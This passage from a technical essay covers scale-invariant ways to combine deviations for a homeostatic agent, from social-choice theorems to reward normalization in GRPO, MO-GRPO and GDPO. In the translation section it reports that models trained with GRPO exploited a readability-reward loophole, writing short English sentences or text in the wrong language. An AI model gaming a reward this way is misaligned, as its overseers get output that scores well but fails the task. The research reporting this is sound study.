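| Geometric mean | 100 tonnes | 801.6 | 787.4 | Fell |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Multiplying phosphorus by 10 multiplies the geometric mean by $\sqrt{10}$ in both years, so the order of the years cannot change.

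Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that products of this kind are the only possibility. Their theorem is about people's utilities, but the mathematics applies to any list of positive numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$. It assumes that the ranking has four properties:

- It is complete and transitive, so it compares every pair of states and never goes round in a circle.
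- It is continuous, so a strict preference survives a small enough change in either state.
- It is monotonic in a weak sense: if every number is larger in one state than in another, the first state ranks strictly higher (or, for losses, strictly lower).
- It stays the same when each variable is multiplied by its own positive constant.

Any such ranking orders the states by

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,w_i},$$

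where no exponent $w_i$ is negative and at least one is positive. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. If the ranking must also respond whenever a single variable changes and the others stay the same, every exponent has to be positive.

To see why, let $y_i=\ln x_i$. Multiplying $x_i$ by $c_i$ adds $\ln c_i$ to $y_i$, and $\ln c_i$ can be any real number because $c_i$ can be any positive number. The ranking must therefore stay the same whatever constant is added to each $y_i$.

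If a state $y$ ties with zero, the point where every $y_i$ is zero, then shifting both by $y$ shows that $2y$ ties with $y$, and so with zero. The halfway point $y/2$ must also tie with zero. If it were better, shifting both by $y/2$ would make $y$ better than $y/2$, and therefore better than zero, which contradicts the tie. The same reasoning covers every other rational multiple of $y$, and continuity extends the result to the irrational ones, so every point on the line through zero and $y$ ties with zero. Another shift shows that the sum of two states that tie with zero also ties with zero.

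The ties therefore form a flat set through zero. They also separate the better states from the worse ones, because by continuity any path between the two must cross a tie. A flat set that does this must be a straight line when there are two variables and a plane when there are three. Shifting it gives parallel lines or planes of ties through all the other states. A ranking whose ties form parallel flat sets is a ranking by a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i y_i$, and the exponential of that sum is the product.

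The theorem does not determine the exponents, so someone has to choose them. With equal exponents, halving one deviation makes up for doubling another. If temperature has twice the exponent of glucose, halving the temperature deviation makes up for quadrupling the glucose deviation. An exponent has no unit, so changing units does not affect it.

A shared scale allows far more rules. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, gives a result by Nagumo on means of the form

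$$M(x)=f^{-1}\Big[\frac1n\sum_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

If multiplying all the variables by the same factor must multiply the mean by that factor, then $M$ is either the geometric mean or a power mean, such as the ordinary average or the root mean square. A designer who has already divided by tolerances needs only this weaker invariance, so they can choose squares, fourth powers or any other power. The exponential rule is not in this family, which is why even a common factor could change the choice made under it.

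*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) applied the social choice approach to pollution indices, and Welsch summarizes the results. One result is that an index cannot depend on both temperature and a pollutant load if it must remain valid under any change of zero or unit in temperature and any change of unit in the load. Some water-quality indices combine the two anyway. A homeostatic agent avoids this problem because subtracting the set point removes the arbitrary zero. However, the difference is zero whenever a variable is at its set point, and the theorem's conditions exclude zeros.

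### Applying the product to deviations

If an agent multiplies the deviations together, the product is zero whenever any variable is at its set point. At a body temperature of 45 °C, Keramati and Gutkin's failure limit, and glucose at its set point of 5.0 mmol/L, the product is $8\times0=0$. The agent would rate this state as highly as one with both variables at their set points, and more highly than 37.5 °C and 6.0 mmol/L, which gives $0.5\times1.0=0.5$.

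No choice of exponents avoids this. Weymark and Tsui show that once zeros are allowed, no continuous, scale-invariant ranking can respond to every change in a single variable. With equal exponents, for example, a temperature deviation of 0.1 °C with a glucose deviation of 2 mmol/L ties with 0.2 °C and 1 mmol/L, since both products are 0.2. The tie remains as both temperature deviations shrink toward zero in the same proportion, so by continuity it also holds at zero, and the agent is indifferent to glucose when temperature is on target.

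The product also rewards precision without limit. Cutting a deviation from 0.01 to 0.001 divides the loss by ten, as does cutting one from 10 to 1. An agent could be rewarded as much for reducing a temperature error by 0.009 degrees as for bringing glucose down from 15 to 6 mmol/L. Few thermometers can measure such a small temperature change reliably, so the agent would be responding to measurement noise. If its reward were the fall in the logarithm of the loss, it would get the same reward for each further tenfold improvement and would always have an incentive to keep correcting a variable.

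The agent tends to work first on the variable that is already close to its set point. Suppose the set points are 37 °C and 5.0 mmol/L, and the agent starts at 38.5 °C and 6.0 mmol/L. Cooling by 0.5 °C reduces the product of the two deviations from 1.5 to 1.0, while lowering glucose by 0.5 mmol/L reduces it to 0.75. The agent therefore lowers glucose before treating the fever, because that step removes half of the glucose deviation, while cooling removes only a third of the temperature deviation. It makes the same choice when glucose is measured in mg/dL, so the rule is scale-invariant here.

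Products have the opposite effect when larger numbers are better. *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) gives the Human Development Index, the United Nations' combined measure of health, education and income, as an example of geometric averaging, and lists among the method's advantages that it penalizes inequality between the components. A country with scores of 5 and 5 has a product of 25, so it does better than one with 9 and 1, whose product is 9. If the numbers are deviations, the lower product is better, and the agent prefers 9 and 1.

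Welsch overlooks this difference when he calls the geometric mean relatively "prudent" for pollutants. The description fits assets, where no amount of one can make up for having none of another. With pollutants, cutting one close to zero can make up for any finite increase in the other, which the arithmetic mean would not allow.

Adding a constant to each deviation removes the zeros. The rule becomes

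$$\prod_i(|d_i|+k_i)=\prod_i k_i\;\prod_i\Big(1+\frac{|d_i|}{k_i}\Big).$$

The first product on the right is the same for every state, so the ranking depends only on the deviations divided by the constants. Each $k_i$ has the same unit as its variable and acts as a tolerance. A programmer who adds 1 to every deviation has therefore chosen a tolerance of one unit for each variable. The next table compares cooling by 1.0 °C with lowering glucose by 0.6 mmol/L, again starting from 38.5 °C and 6.0 mmol/L.

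| Rule | Glucose unit | Loss after cooling | Loss after lowering glucose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | mmol/L | 0.5 | 0.6 | Cool |
| Plain product | mg/dL | 9.0 | 10.8 | Cool |
| Add 1 to each deviation | mmol/L | 3.0 | 3.5 | Cool |
| Add 1 to each deviation | mg/dL | 28.5 | 20.5 | Lower glucose |

The constant doesn't remove the preference for finishing the smaller task either. Suppose both variables are 3 tolerances from their set points, the agent can reduce the total deviation by 4 tolerances, and $k_i$ equals the tolerance. Leaving each variable 1 tolerance away gives a loss of $2\times2=4$, while leaving one at its set point and the other 2 tolerances away gives $1\times3=3$. The agent therefore brings one variable exactly to its set point and leaves the other outside its tolerance range, although it could have brought both to the edge of their ranges.

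### Nash's product and the failure limits

The product works better if it multiplies something the agent wants more of. John Nash used such a product in his 1950 theory of bargaining. Two people each know what they will get if they fail to agree, and under Nash's axioms they choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over those amounts. The solution does not depend on the scale of either person's utility. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) calls the product of consumers' utilities the "Nash product" and shows that consumers who each care about a single good have Cobb-Douglas preferences in aggregate.

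For an agent, damage or death corresponds to failing to agree in bargaining, so the agent could maximize the product of its variables' distances from their failure limits. If any variable reaches its limit, the product falls to zero, its lowest value, however good the others are. A step of a given size away from a limit also raises the product by a larger proportion when the variable is close to that limit.

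With a limit of 45 °C for temperature and an illustrative limit of 30 mmol/L for glucose, the distances at 38.5 °C and 6.0 mmol/L are 6.5 and 24. Cooling by 0.5 °C raises the product by 7.7%, and lowering glucose by 0.5 mmol/L raises it by 2.1%. These percentages are the same in any unit, but they depend on the limits:

| Temperature limit | Glucose limit | Gain from cooling | Gain from lowering glucose |
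|---|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | 30 mmol/L | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| 42 °C | 30 mmol/L | 14.3% | 2.1% |
| 45 °C | 10 mmol/L | 7.7% | 12.5% |

With the temperature limit at 45 °C, the agent lowers glucose first whenever it believes that the glucose limit is below 12.5 mmol/L.

The distance from an upper limit also goes on growing below the set point. At 36 °C the body is 9 °C from the upper limit, farther than at 37 °C, so the agent would keep cooling a healthy body. One remedy is to use $M_i-|d_i|$, where $M_i$ is the distance from the set point to the failure limit. This is largest at the set point. Maximizing the product of these margins is the same as minimizing

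$$\sum_i-\ln\Big(1-\frac{|d_i|}{M_i}\Big).$$

For small deviations, each term is close to $|d_i|/M_i$, so the agent behaves as if it were using a linear sum with tolerances of 8 °C and 25 mmol/L. The distance between each set point and its failure limit therefore serves as a unit, although the product was supposed to make units unnecessary.

The rule also works only when every variable is on the safe side of its limit. At 46 °C and 31 mmol/L, both margins are −1 and their product is +1, so the rule ranks this state above one with a variable exactly at its limit, where the product is 0.

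### When only the band edges are known

A designer might know where each tolerance band ends without knowing how a degree outside one band compares with a millimole per litre outside another. Each variable has a signed margin, $\tau_i-|d_i|$, which is positive inside the band, zero at the edge and negative outside. The designer would like a rule that uses these zeros but is unaffected by rescaling each margin independently.

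The earlier proof does not apply when values can be positive or negative, because negative numbers have no real logarithms. The result is also worse in this case, since Weymark and Tsui show that a continuous, scale-invariant ranking that favours improvement in every variable must depend on one variable alone. Nebel gives a shorter proof than theirs, and its main argument for two variables goes as follows.

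Each state is a pair of margins, with temperature first and glucose second. In the state $(0,0)$, both variables are at the edges of their bands. Rescaling can turn any state with temperature inside its band and glucose outside into any other such state. A rule without scales must therefore rank all these states as better than $(0,0)$ or all of them as worse. The same is true of the states with temperature outside and glucose inside.

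Suppose that both kinds are worse than $(0,0)$. Then $(0,-1)$ is also worse, since improving both of its margins slightly still gives a state worse than $(0,0)$. By continuity, $(0,-1)$ is worse than every state close enough to $(0,0)$, including $(-\delta,0)$ for some small $\delta$. By the same reasoning, $(-\delta,0)$ is worse than $(0,-\varepsilon)$ for some small $\varepsilon$. But multiplying the glucose margins of $(0,-1)$ and $(-\delta,0)$ by $\varepsilon$ makes $(0,-\varepsilon)$ worse than $(-\delta,0)$, a contradiction.

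A parallel argument rules out both kinds being better. One kind must be better and the other worse, so a single variable decides whether a state is better than $(0,0)$. Nebel then extends the result to every pair of states. If the decisive variable is temperature, the agent will not give up even a little cooling to prevent a dangerous glucose level.

### Priority orders, head counts and partial rankings

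The theorem applies to continuous rankings, so a designer can avoid it by using a discontinuous one, such as a fixed priority order. For example, the agent could compare temperature deviations first and consider glucose only if they are equal. Multiplying either variable by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, and neither does squaring the deviations or taking their square roots, because the rule uses only their order.

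The drawback is that no improvement in glucose can justify even a tiny deviation in temperature. The agent prefers 37.00 °C with a glucose level of 25 mmol/L to 37.01 °C with a glucose level of 5 mmol/L. It would have the same preference if the temperatures differed by a millionth of a degree, and would reverse it only if they were exactly equal. Precise temperature readings are rarely equal, so glucose hardly ever affects the agent's choice.

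Rounding makes ties more common. If the thermometer reports whole degrees, 37.00 and 37.01 °C both read as 37, and the agent uses glucose to choose between them. But the size of the rounding step is a scale. So is the threshold in a priority order that lets the agent move on once the first variable is good enough. The thresholded agents that Smith and colleagues tested failed on two maps when the alignment objective shrank but the threshold stayed the same.

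Counting the variables outside their bands requires only the band edges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a similar rule from poverty measurement that ranks societies by the number of people below a welfare level of zero and lets one person, fixed in advance, break ties. An agent could minimize the number of variables outside their bands and use temperature to break ties. Rescaling the margins would not change its ranking, but the rule counts a slight fever the same as a lethal one. At 37.6 °C and 6.1 mmol/L, both variables are just outside their bands. At 44.9 °C and 6.0 mmol/L, only temperature is outside its band, so the agent prefers the second state.

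A designer can instead give up completeness. The Pareto ordering ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good on every variable and better on at least one. Rescaling the variables does not change this ordering, but it does not rank a fever against high glucose.

Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, show what such a ranking leaves undecided. In their example, an oil prospector wants to make money and limit environmental damage, and must decide whether to run a seismic test and whether to drill. Four policies remain after removing every policy that another one beats:

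| Policy | Expected payoff | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test, then drill unless the result is poor | 22.5 | 17.56 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.2 |
| Test, then drill only after the best result | 11 | 12.78 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The list includes both the most profitable policy and doing nothing. In larger problems, there can be too many remaining policies to compute. Marinescu and colleagues therefore ask the decision-maker to compare a few pairs of outcomes, and they infer other preferences from the answers. Even a few answers greatly reduced the number of policies left. Each answer also limits the possible exchange rates between the objectives. For example, if the prospector prefers the first policy to the second, an extra 2.5 in payoff must be worth at least an extra 3.36 in damage, provided each unit counts the same throughout.

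### Constraints with adaptive multipliers

Instead of combining the deviations in a loss with fixed weights, a designer can require the agent to keep each variable inside its own band. A common way of training such an agent gives each variable a multiplier, a weight that changes during training. The agent minimizes its effort plus $\sum_i\lambda_i|d_i|$, and the program updates each multiplier by

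$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,(|d_i|-\tau_i)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight on a variable rises while the variable is outside its band and falls while it is inside, so the designer doesn't have to choose the weights in advance.

Using constraints still requires tolerances, but each band only has to be acceptable in itself, whereas a sum of squares requires the edges of the bands to be equally harmful. If the agent can keep every variable within its band, the designer never has to compare a degree with a millimole per litre.

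The unit doesn't affect which policies meet the bands, but it does affect the speed of learning. Switching glucose from mmol/L to mg/dL makes its excess 18 times as large, so its multiplier rises 18 times as fast. The program then applies that multiplier to a deviation that is also 18 times as large, so the pressure to correct glucose grows 324 times as fast unless the designer divides glucose's step size by 324. If the multipliers still settle, the agent ends with every variable in its band either way.

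The outcome is different if the bands conflict. Suppose both deviations are measured in tolerances, so each limit is 1, and the agent must leave a total of 3 tolerances uncorrected every hour. At least one variable must then be outside its band. Both multipliers keep growing, and the agent switches to whichever variable has the larger weight. Over time, the two weights therefore grow at the same rate, so the average excess is the same for both variables and each deviation averages 1.5 tolerances.

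This equal division comes from the equal step sizes. Nobody has judged that the two variables should share the shortfall. If the program now records glucose in units 18 times smaller and converts its limit correctly, the effective weights grow at the same rate only when

$$\bar{x}-1=324\,(\bar{y}-1),\qquad \bar{x}+\bar{y}=3,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average deviations of temperature and glucose in tolerances. Temperature then averages 1.997 tolerances and glucose 1.003. The body is at about 38.0 °C on average, while glucose is almost exactly at the edge of its band. The factor of 324 is the same one that a change from mmol/L to mg/dL produces in a sum of squares. Here it appears although the designer converted every tolerance, because nobody converted the step size.

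### From people to variables

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether a rule could combine individual rankings into a single social ranking, and he proved that no rule can meet five conditions at once when there are more than two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule must work for all possible individual rankings and produce a complete, transitive social ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must too. The social ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's strict preferences may always prevail.

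A simple majority rule shows one way to fail. Welsch gives made-up readings of three pollutants in three successive years:

| Year | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three pollutants rose from year 1 to year 2, and two rose from year 2 to year 3, yet two were lower in year 3 than in year 1. Majority rule therefore ranks year 1 as better than year 2, year 2 as better than year 3, and year 3 as better than year 1. An agent that followed the majority of its variables could cycle through the same states indefinitely.

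Rankings contain no information about how strongly people feel. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that using numerical utilities instead does not avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem if each person's utility has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Under Arrow's conditions, the group's ranking of two options can depend only on each person's utilities for those two. But multiplying a person's utilities by 100 and subtracting 200 turns a gain from 2 to 3 into a gain from 0 to 100. The group's ranking therefore can depend only on the direction of each person's gain, not its size, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

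Range normalization, under which an added plan could reverse the order of two others, avoids this result by violating the condition that only the two options matter. The other way out is to make some comparisons between people, and the kind of comparison determines which rules become possible. Each one has a counterpart for an agent's variables:

| What people's utilities have in common | Example of a rule this allows | Counterpart for variables |
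|---|---|---|
| Levels | Judge a society by its worst-off person | Judge a state by its worst normalized deviation |
| Units | Add up the utilities | Add up harms at fixed exchange rates |
| Zero points | Count the people below zero | Count the variables outside their bands |
| Levels, units and zero points | Add up utilities after giving more weight to the worse-off | Add up powers of the normalized deviations |

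Writers on engineering disagree about how far Arrow's theorem applies to a single designer with several criteria. *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) holds that the theorem is only indirectly relevant, while other writers hold that it applies fully. Three differences between people and variables matter for a homeostatic agent.

Arrow's rule must work for any rankings people might have. A designer needs only one ranking of states and knows in advance that harm increases with distance from each set point. This weakens Arrow's argument but not Weymark and Tsui's, because their theorem already concerns a single ranking.

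Sen's argument also depends on moving the zero of each scale, but a deviation has a fixed zero. A glucose deviation that grows from 2 to 3 mmol/L has grown by half in any unit. The fixed zero preserves the ratios that the weighted product uses. Sen's result therefore does not apply to an agent's variables, but the only continuous, scale-invariant rule this allows is the weighted product, under which a lethal fever counts as harmless when glucose is on target.

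The greatest difference is that variables are easier to compare than people's welfare. If welfare is a private feeling, it may be impossible to say whether one person gains more than another. Deviations within one body can lead to the same outcomes, such as unconsciousness or death, so a doctor can compare them by their risks. Scientists can sometimes supply the exchange rate directly. Welsch cites an estimate that a kilotonne of phosphorus over-fertilizes water as much as ten kilotonnes of nitrogen, which is enough to add the two loads in any unit. Where such knowledge exists, the premise of Sen's theorem is false, and the designer has no reason to avoid scales.

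The exchange rate often need not be exact. When no index is clearly right, Welsch suggests calculating many of them, with different normalizations and aggregation rules, and seeing how often they agree. A designer can do the same with tolerances. With squared deviations, an agent at 38.5 °C and 6.0 mmol/L that can either cool by 0.5 °C or lower glucose by 0.5 mmol/L will cool first if

$$\frac{1.25}{\tau_T^{2}}>\frac{0.75}{\tau_G^{2}},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{\tau_G}{\tau_T}>0.77,$$

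where $\tau_T$ is the temperature tolerance in °C and $\tau_G$ the glucose tolerance in mmol/L. The ratio in the running example is 2. With the temperature tolerance fixed at 0.5 °C, the glucose tolerance could be anything above 0.39 mmol/L without changing the decision.

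## When the learning algorithm rescales the objectives itself

A designer can choose every tolerance carefully and still train an agent that ignores them, because the training code often rescales the rewards before the agent learns from them. Programmers do this because neural networks learn poorly when the numbers they must predict are very large or very small, or when the typical size of those numbers keeps changing as the agent improves.

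The usual solution, adaptive value normalization, goes back to PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values the network has to predict, and trains the network on standardized versions of them. When the mean or standard deviation changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in the original unit. If the reward is a sum over several variables, PopArt doesn't change how the designer scaled them relative to one another, because it divides the whole sum by one number.

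Many programs also rescale the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the agent's average from the same state. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* that standard implementations of PPO, the algorithm in the air-handling controller, standardize the advantages in each batch of experience. This too is harmless if the program standardizes the combined advantage, but standardizing each variable's advantage separately cancels out the tolerances.

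### Adding first, standardizing afterwards

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16.
2. Several reward functions score each answer, and the program adds up the scores.
3. The program subtracts the group's average total from each total and divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals. The result is the answer's advantage.
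4. The program makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

If $S_g$ is the total for answer $g$, the advantage is

$$A_g=\frac{S_g-\operatorname{mean}(S)}{\operatorname{std}(S)}.$$

Suppose there are two independent rewards with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Their variances add up to 101, so the total has a standard deviation of about 10.05. The covariance of each reward with the total is its own variance, which gives correlations of

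$$\frac{100}{10\times10.05}\approx0.995\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1\times10.05}\approx0.10.$$

Subtracting the mean and dividing by a constant does not change a correlation, so these are also the correlations with the advantage. The model learns almost entirely from the first reward.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version that allows for rewards that are not independent:

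$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^{2}+X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$, $\sigma$ is that of the total, and $X_i$ is the sum of reward $i$'s covariances with the other rewards. In the example, a correlation of −0.1 between the two rewards is enough to bring the second one's correlation with the advantage down to zero. If they conflict any more than that, training works against the second reward. Conflict can also shrink the standard deviation of the total towards zero, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that dividing by such a small number amplifies noise.

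A change of unit has the same effect here as in a sum of squares. Suppose the squared penalties for temperature and glucose vary equally from one plan to the next. If the laboratory switches to mg/dL and nobody converts the tolerance, the glucose penalty varies 324 times as much, and temperature's correlation with the advantage falls from 0.71 to 0.003.

GRPO therefore keeps the designer's scales, right or wrong. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard deviations as implicit weights in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*. These weights are accidental when the scores come from unrelated reward models, but the designer intends them when penalties are measured in tolerances, because a variable that hardly differs between plans should hardly affect the choice between them.

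GRPO cancels a reward's coefficient when only that reward varies within a group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) adds a reward for accurate predictions to the training of language-model agents. When every attempt in a group fails at the task, the attempts differ mainly in this extra reward. Its coefficient $\lambda$ scales both the differences and their standard deviation, so it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. Changing $\lambda$ over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

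### Standardizing each reward before adding

Ichihara and colleagues propose standardizing each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_g^{\mathrm{MO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_{i,g}-\operatorname{mean}(R_i)}{\operatorname{std}(R_i)}.$$

If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage. For two rewards this is 0.71, whatever their original standard deviations. The unit no longer matters, but neither does the tolerance:

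$$\frac{R/\tau-\operatorname{mean}(R/\tau)}{\operatorname{std}(R/\tau)}=\frac{R-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

Squaring the tolerance makes no difference, because any constant multiplier cancels in the same way.

An answer's score now also depends on the other answers in its group, as it did with range normalization. In the earlier example with plans A to D, dividing by the group's standard deviations gives the same reversal. The agent prefers B to A when plan D is not on the list, but prefers A to B when D is added.

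Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a task with 50 actions and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO, which learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. The test shows that a noisy reward can interfere with learning from a more precise one. But the same action is best on average for all three rewards, so the test provides little evidence about variables that compete.

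The translation tests gave the model separate rewards for accuracy and readability, which conflict. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained model's translations were better than the original model's. The next table gives the results for English to Japanese.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Readability | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
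| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina, original | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, so GRPO optimized for readability. In one case, instead of writing in Japanese, the Llama model wrote a short English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability.

Much of the damage came from a loophole in the readability measure. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were in another language with GRPO, compared with 5.6% with MO-GRPO. After the researchers added a large penalty for outputs that were not in Chinese, these figures fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. The judge then preferred the two methods' translations to the original model's at similar rates, 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

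In a third test, the rewards were a general quality score, which favours long answers, and a length score, which favours answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO ended at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues think a model should stay close to the original when two important rewards conflict, but this model learned almost nothing. If two standardized rewards have correlation $\rho$, each one's correlation with their sum is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which approaches zero as $\rho$ approaches $-1$, where the rewards conflict completely.

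### GDPO and the effect of weights

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separate standardization, then adds the standardized rewards and standardizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that the advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. It applies any weights after the first standardization, which would otherwise cancel them.

They argue that GRPO loses information. Suppose a model writes two answers, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the first answer earns neither. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. Standardizing each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second earns both.

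In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) make a related objection about image captions, that GRPO cannot distinguish between answers whose individual rewards differ but add up to the same total. This is a fault only if the designer did not intend the agent to optimize the total. An agent that measures harm in well-chosen tolerances should be indifferent between penalties of 1 and 3 on two variables and the same penalties reversed.

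Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to call software tools. The model received a reward of 0 or 1 for the format of the call and a reward from −3 to 3 for its correctness. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

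Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the ratio between the two rewards from one group to another, though not within a group, which probably explains the third row. If four answers are equally correct and differ only in format, the division scales that small difference up to a size comparable to the differences in other groups. Without the division, groups whose answers differed by several points of correctness presumably outweighed the training signal for format.

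In mathematics, models were rewarded for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Across three models and five benchmarks, training with GDPO led to fewer overlong answers than training with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Accuracy was higher with GDPO in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The largest gain over GRPO was for a small model on the AIME competition problems, where accuracy was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before either kind of training, so GDPO mostly avoided a loss of accuracy while cutting the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

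Liu and colleagues found that reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Writing a short answer is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the model learned to do it even when its weight was reduced.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this condition, GDPO's accuracy on AIME for a larger model rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight then had a more predictable effect. The condition is a priority order with a threshold, so the designer has restored a judgement about importance that standardizing had removed.

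*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of one reward crowding out another. The researchers trained language models without correct answers to learn from, using one reward for agreement among a model's answers and another for its confidence in each word. When they added the rewards before standardizing, the confidence reward contributed about ten times as much as the agreement reward to the gradient, which determines how training updates the model. Standardizing each reward separately restored the balance and improved accuracy, but the model still deteriorated at around step 240 unless the researchers also added a penalty that preserved variety in its answers.

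Balancing the objectives can weaken the signal from the most important one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practitioners' training logs, reports four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline with a single combined reward. It attributes this to standardizing minor rewards alongside correctness, which diluted the correctness signal. The evidence is weak, since one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, but the dilution follows from the formula. With five uncorrelated rewards, the most important one has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage.

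### Three other ways to set the scale

Bai and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a method based on quantiles, because a single extreme score can take up most of a group's advantage. Their program sorts a group's scores and compresses each gap between neighbours:

$$\text{gap}=\log\left(1+\frac{\text{difference}}{\beta\times\text{interquartile range}}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the compression and the interquartile range comes from the whole batch. It then spaces the answers along a bell curve in proportion to the compressed gaps. If the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 10 and the denominator is 1, the last gap takes up 61% of the total instead of 80%. Unlike plain ranks, the result still shows that the best answer was well ahead.

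A second step removes correlations between rewards, as Mahalanobis distance does. Bai and colleagues report better writing and instruction following from the two steps together. They also report higher "effective information efficiency", but that measure takes equal weighting as the ideal, so a designer cannot use it to judge whether equal weighting is right. Tolerances cancel in this method too, because the difference and the interquartile range contain the same factor.

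Another option is to measure the scale once and keep it fixed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, run the initial model on a set of test questions, record each reward's mean and standard deviation, and use those figures throughout training. They also cap each standardized reward, for example at 5 in either direction. A fixed scale doesn't shrink as the agent improves. Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixed figures and got almost the same results as with MO-GRPO, which suggests that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. They warn that figures from one collection of texts may not suit another.

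For an agent with set points, frozen figures would reflect how well the initial controller regulated each variable. A variable it regulated badly would then have a low weight for the rest of training, like glucose in the earlier example of the person with diabetes.

Xu and colleagues also tested a program that kept adjusting the reward weights so that each reward made up the same share of the total. Formatting improved quickly, so the program cut its weight and raised the weights on harder medical skills, which amplified noise more than it helped the model learn. Formatting then deteriorated, its weight rose again, and the cycle repeated. On 100 difficult medical questions, doctors found 21 severe errors in this model's answers and 9 in those of a model trained with weights that depended on difficulty, risk and overlap between rewards.

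Munn and colleagues instead deliberately keep the designer's ratios. Their robots estimate value separately for each reward, so the program could standardize each reward's advantages separately, but it divides them all by one number, the standard deviation of their sum. If temperature has an advantage of 9 and glucose has one of 1, the ratio is still 9 to 1 afterwards.

The method then gives the main task priority over secondary rewards, such as saving energy. If part of a secondary reward's gradient would harm the task, the method removes that part. The amount removed depends on the direction of the task's gradient but not on its size. If temperature were the task and glucose a secondary reward, even a tiny benefit to temperature could therefore block a large correction to glucose when the two conflicted. The full method outperformed ordinary PPO by an average of 4.6% on 13 simulated robot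 tasks. This result is not evidence about normalization, because ordinary PPO also preserves the ratios.

| Method | What the program divides by | Designer's tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Spread of the total within a group | Kept, if more than one variable differs |
| MO-GRPO and GDPO | Spread of each reward within a group | Cancelled |
| Bai and colleagues | Compressed gaps for each reward | Cancelled |
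| Xu and colleagues | Spread of each reward before training | Replaced by the initial spread |
| Munn and colleagues | Spread of the summed advantages | Kept |

### A steady variable and a stuck one

None of these studies trained an agent to keep variables at set points, so the effect of separate standardization on temperature and glucose is inferred from the formulas. Suppose the agent has a fever of 38.5 °C and a glucose level very close to 5.0 mmol/L. It compares four plans, and its penalty for each variable is the square of the deviation from the set point, measured in tolerances.

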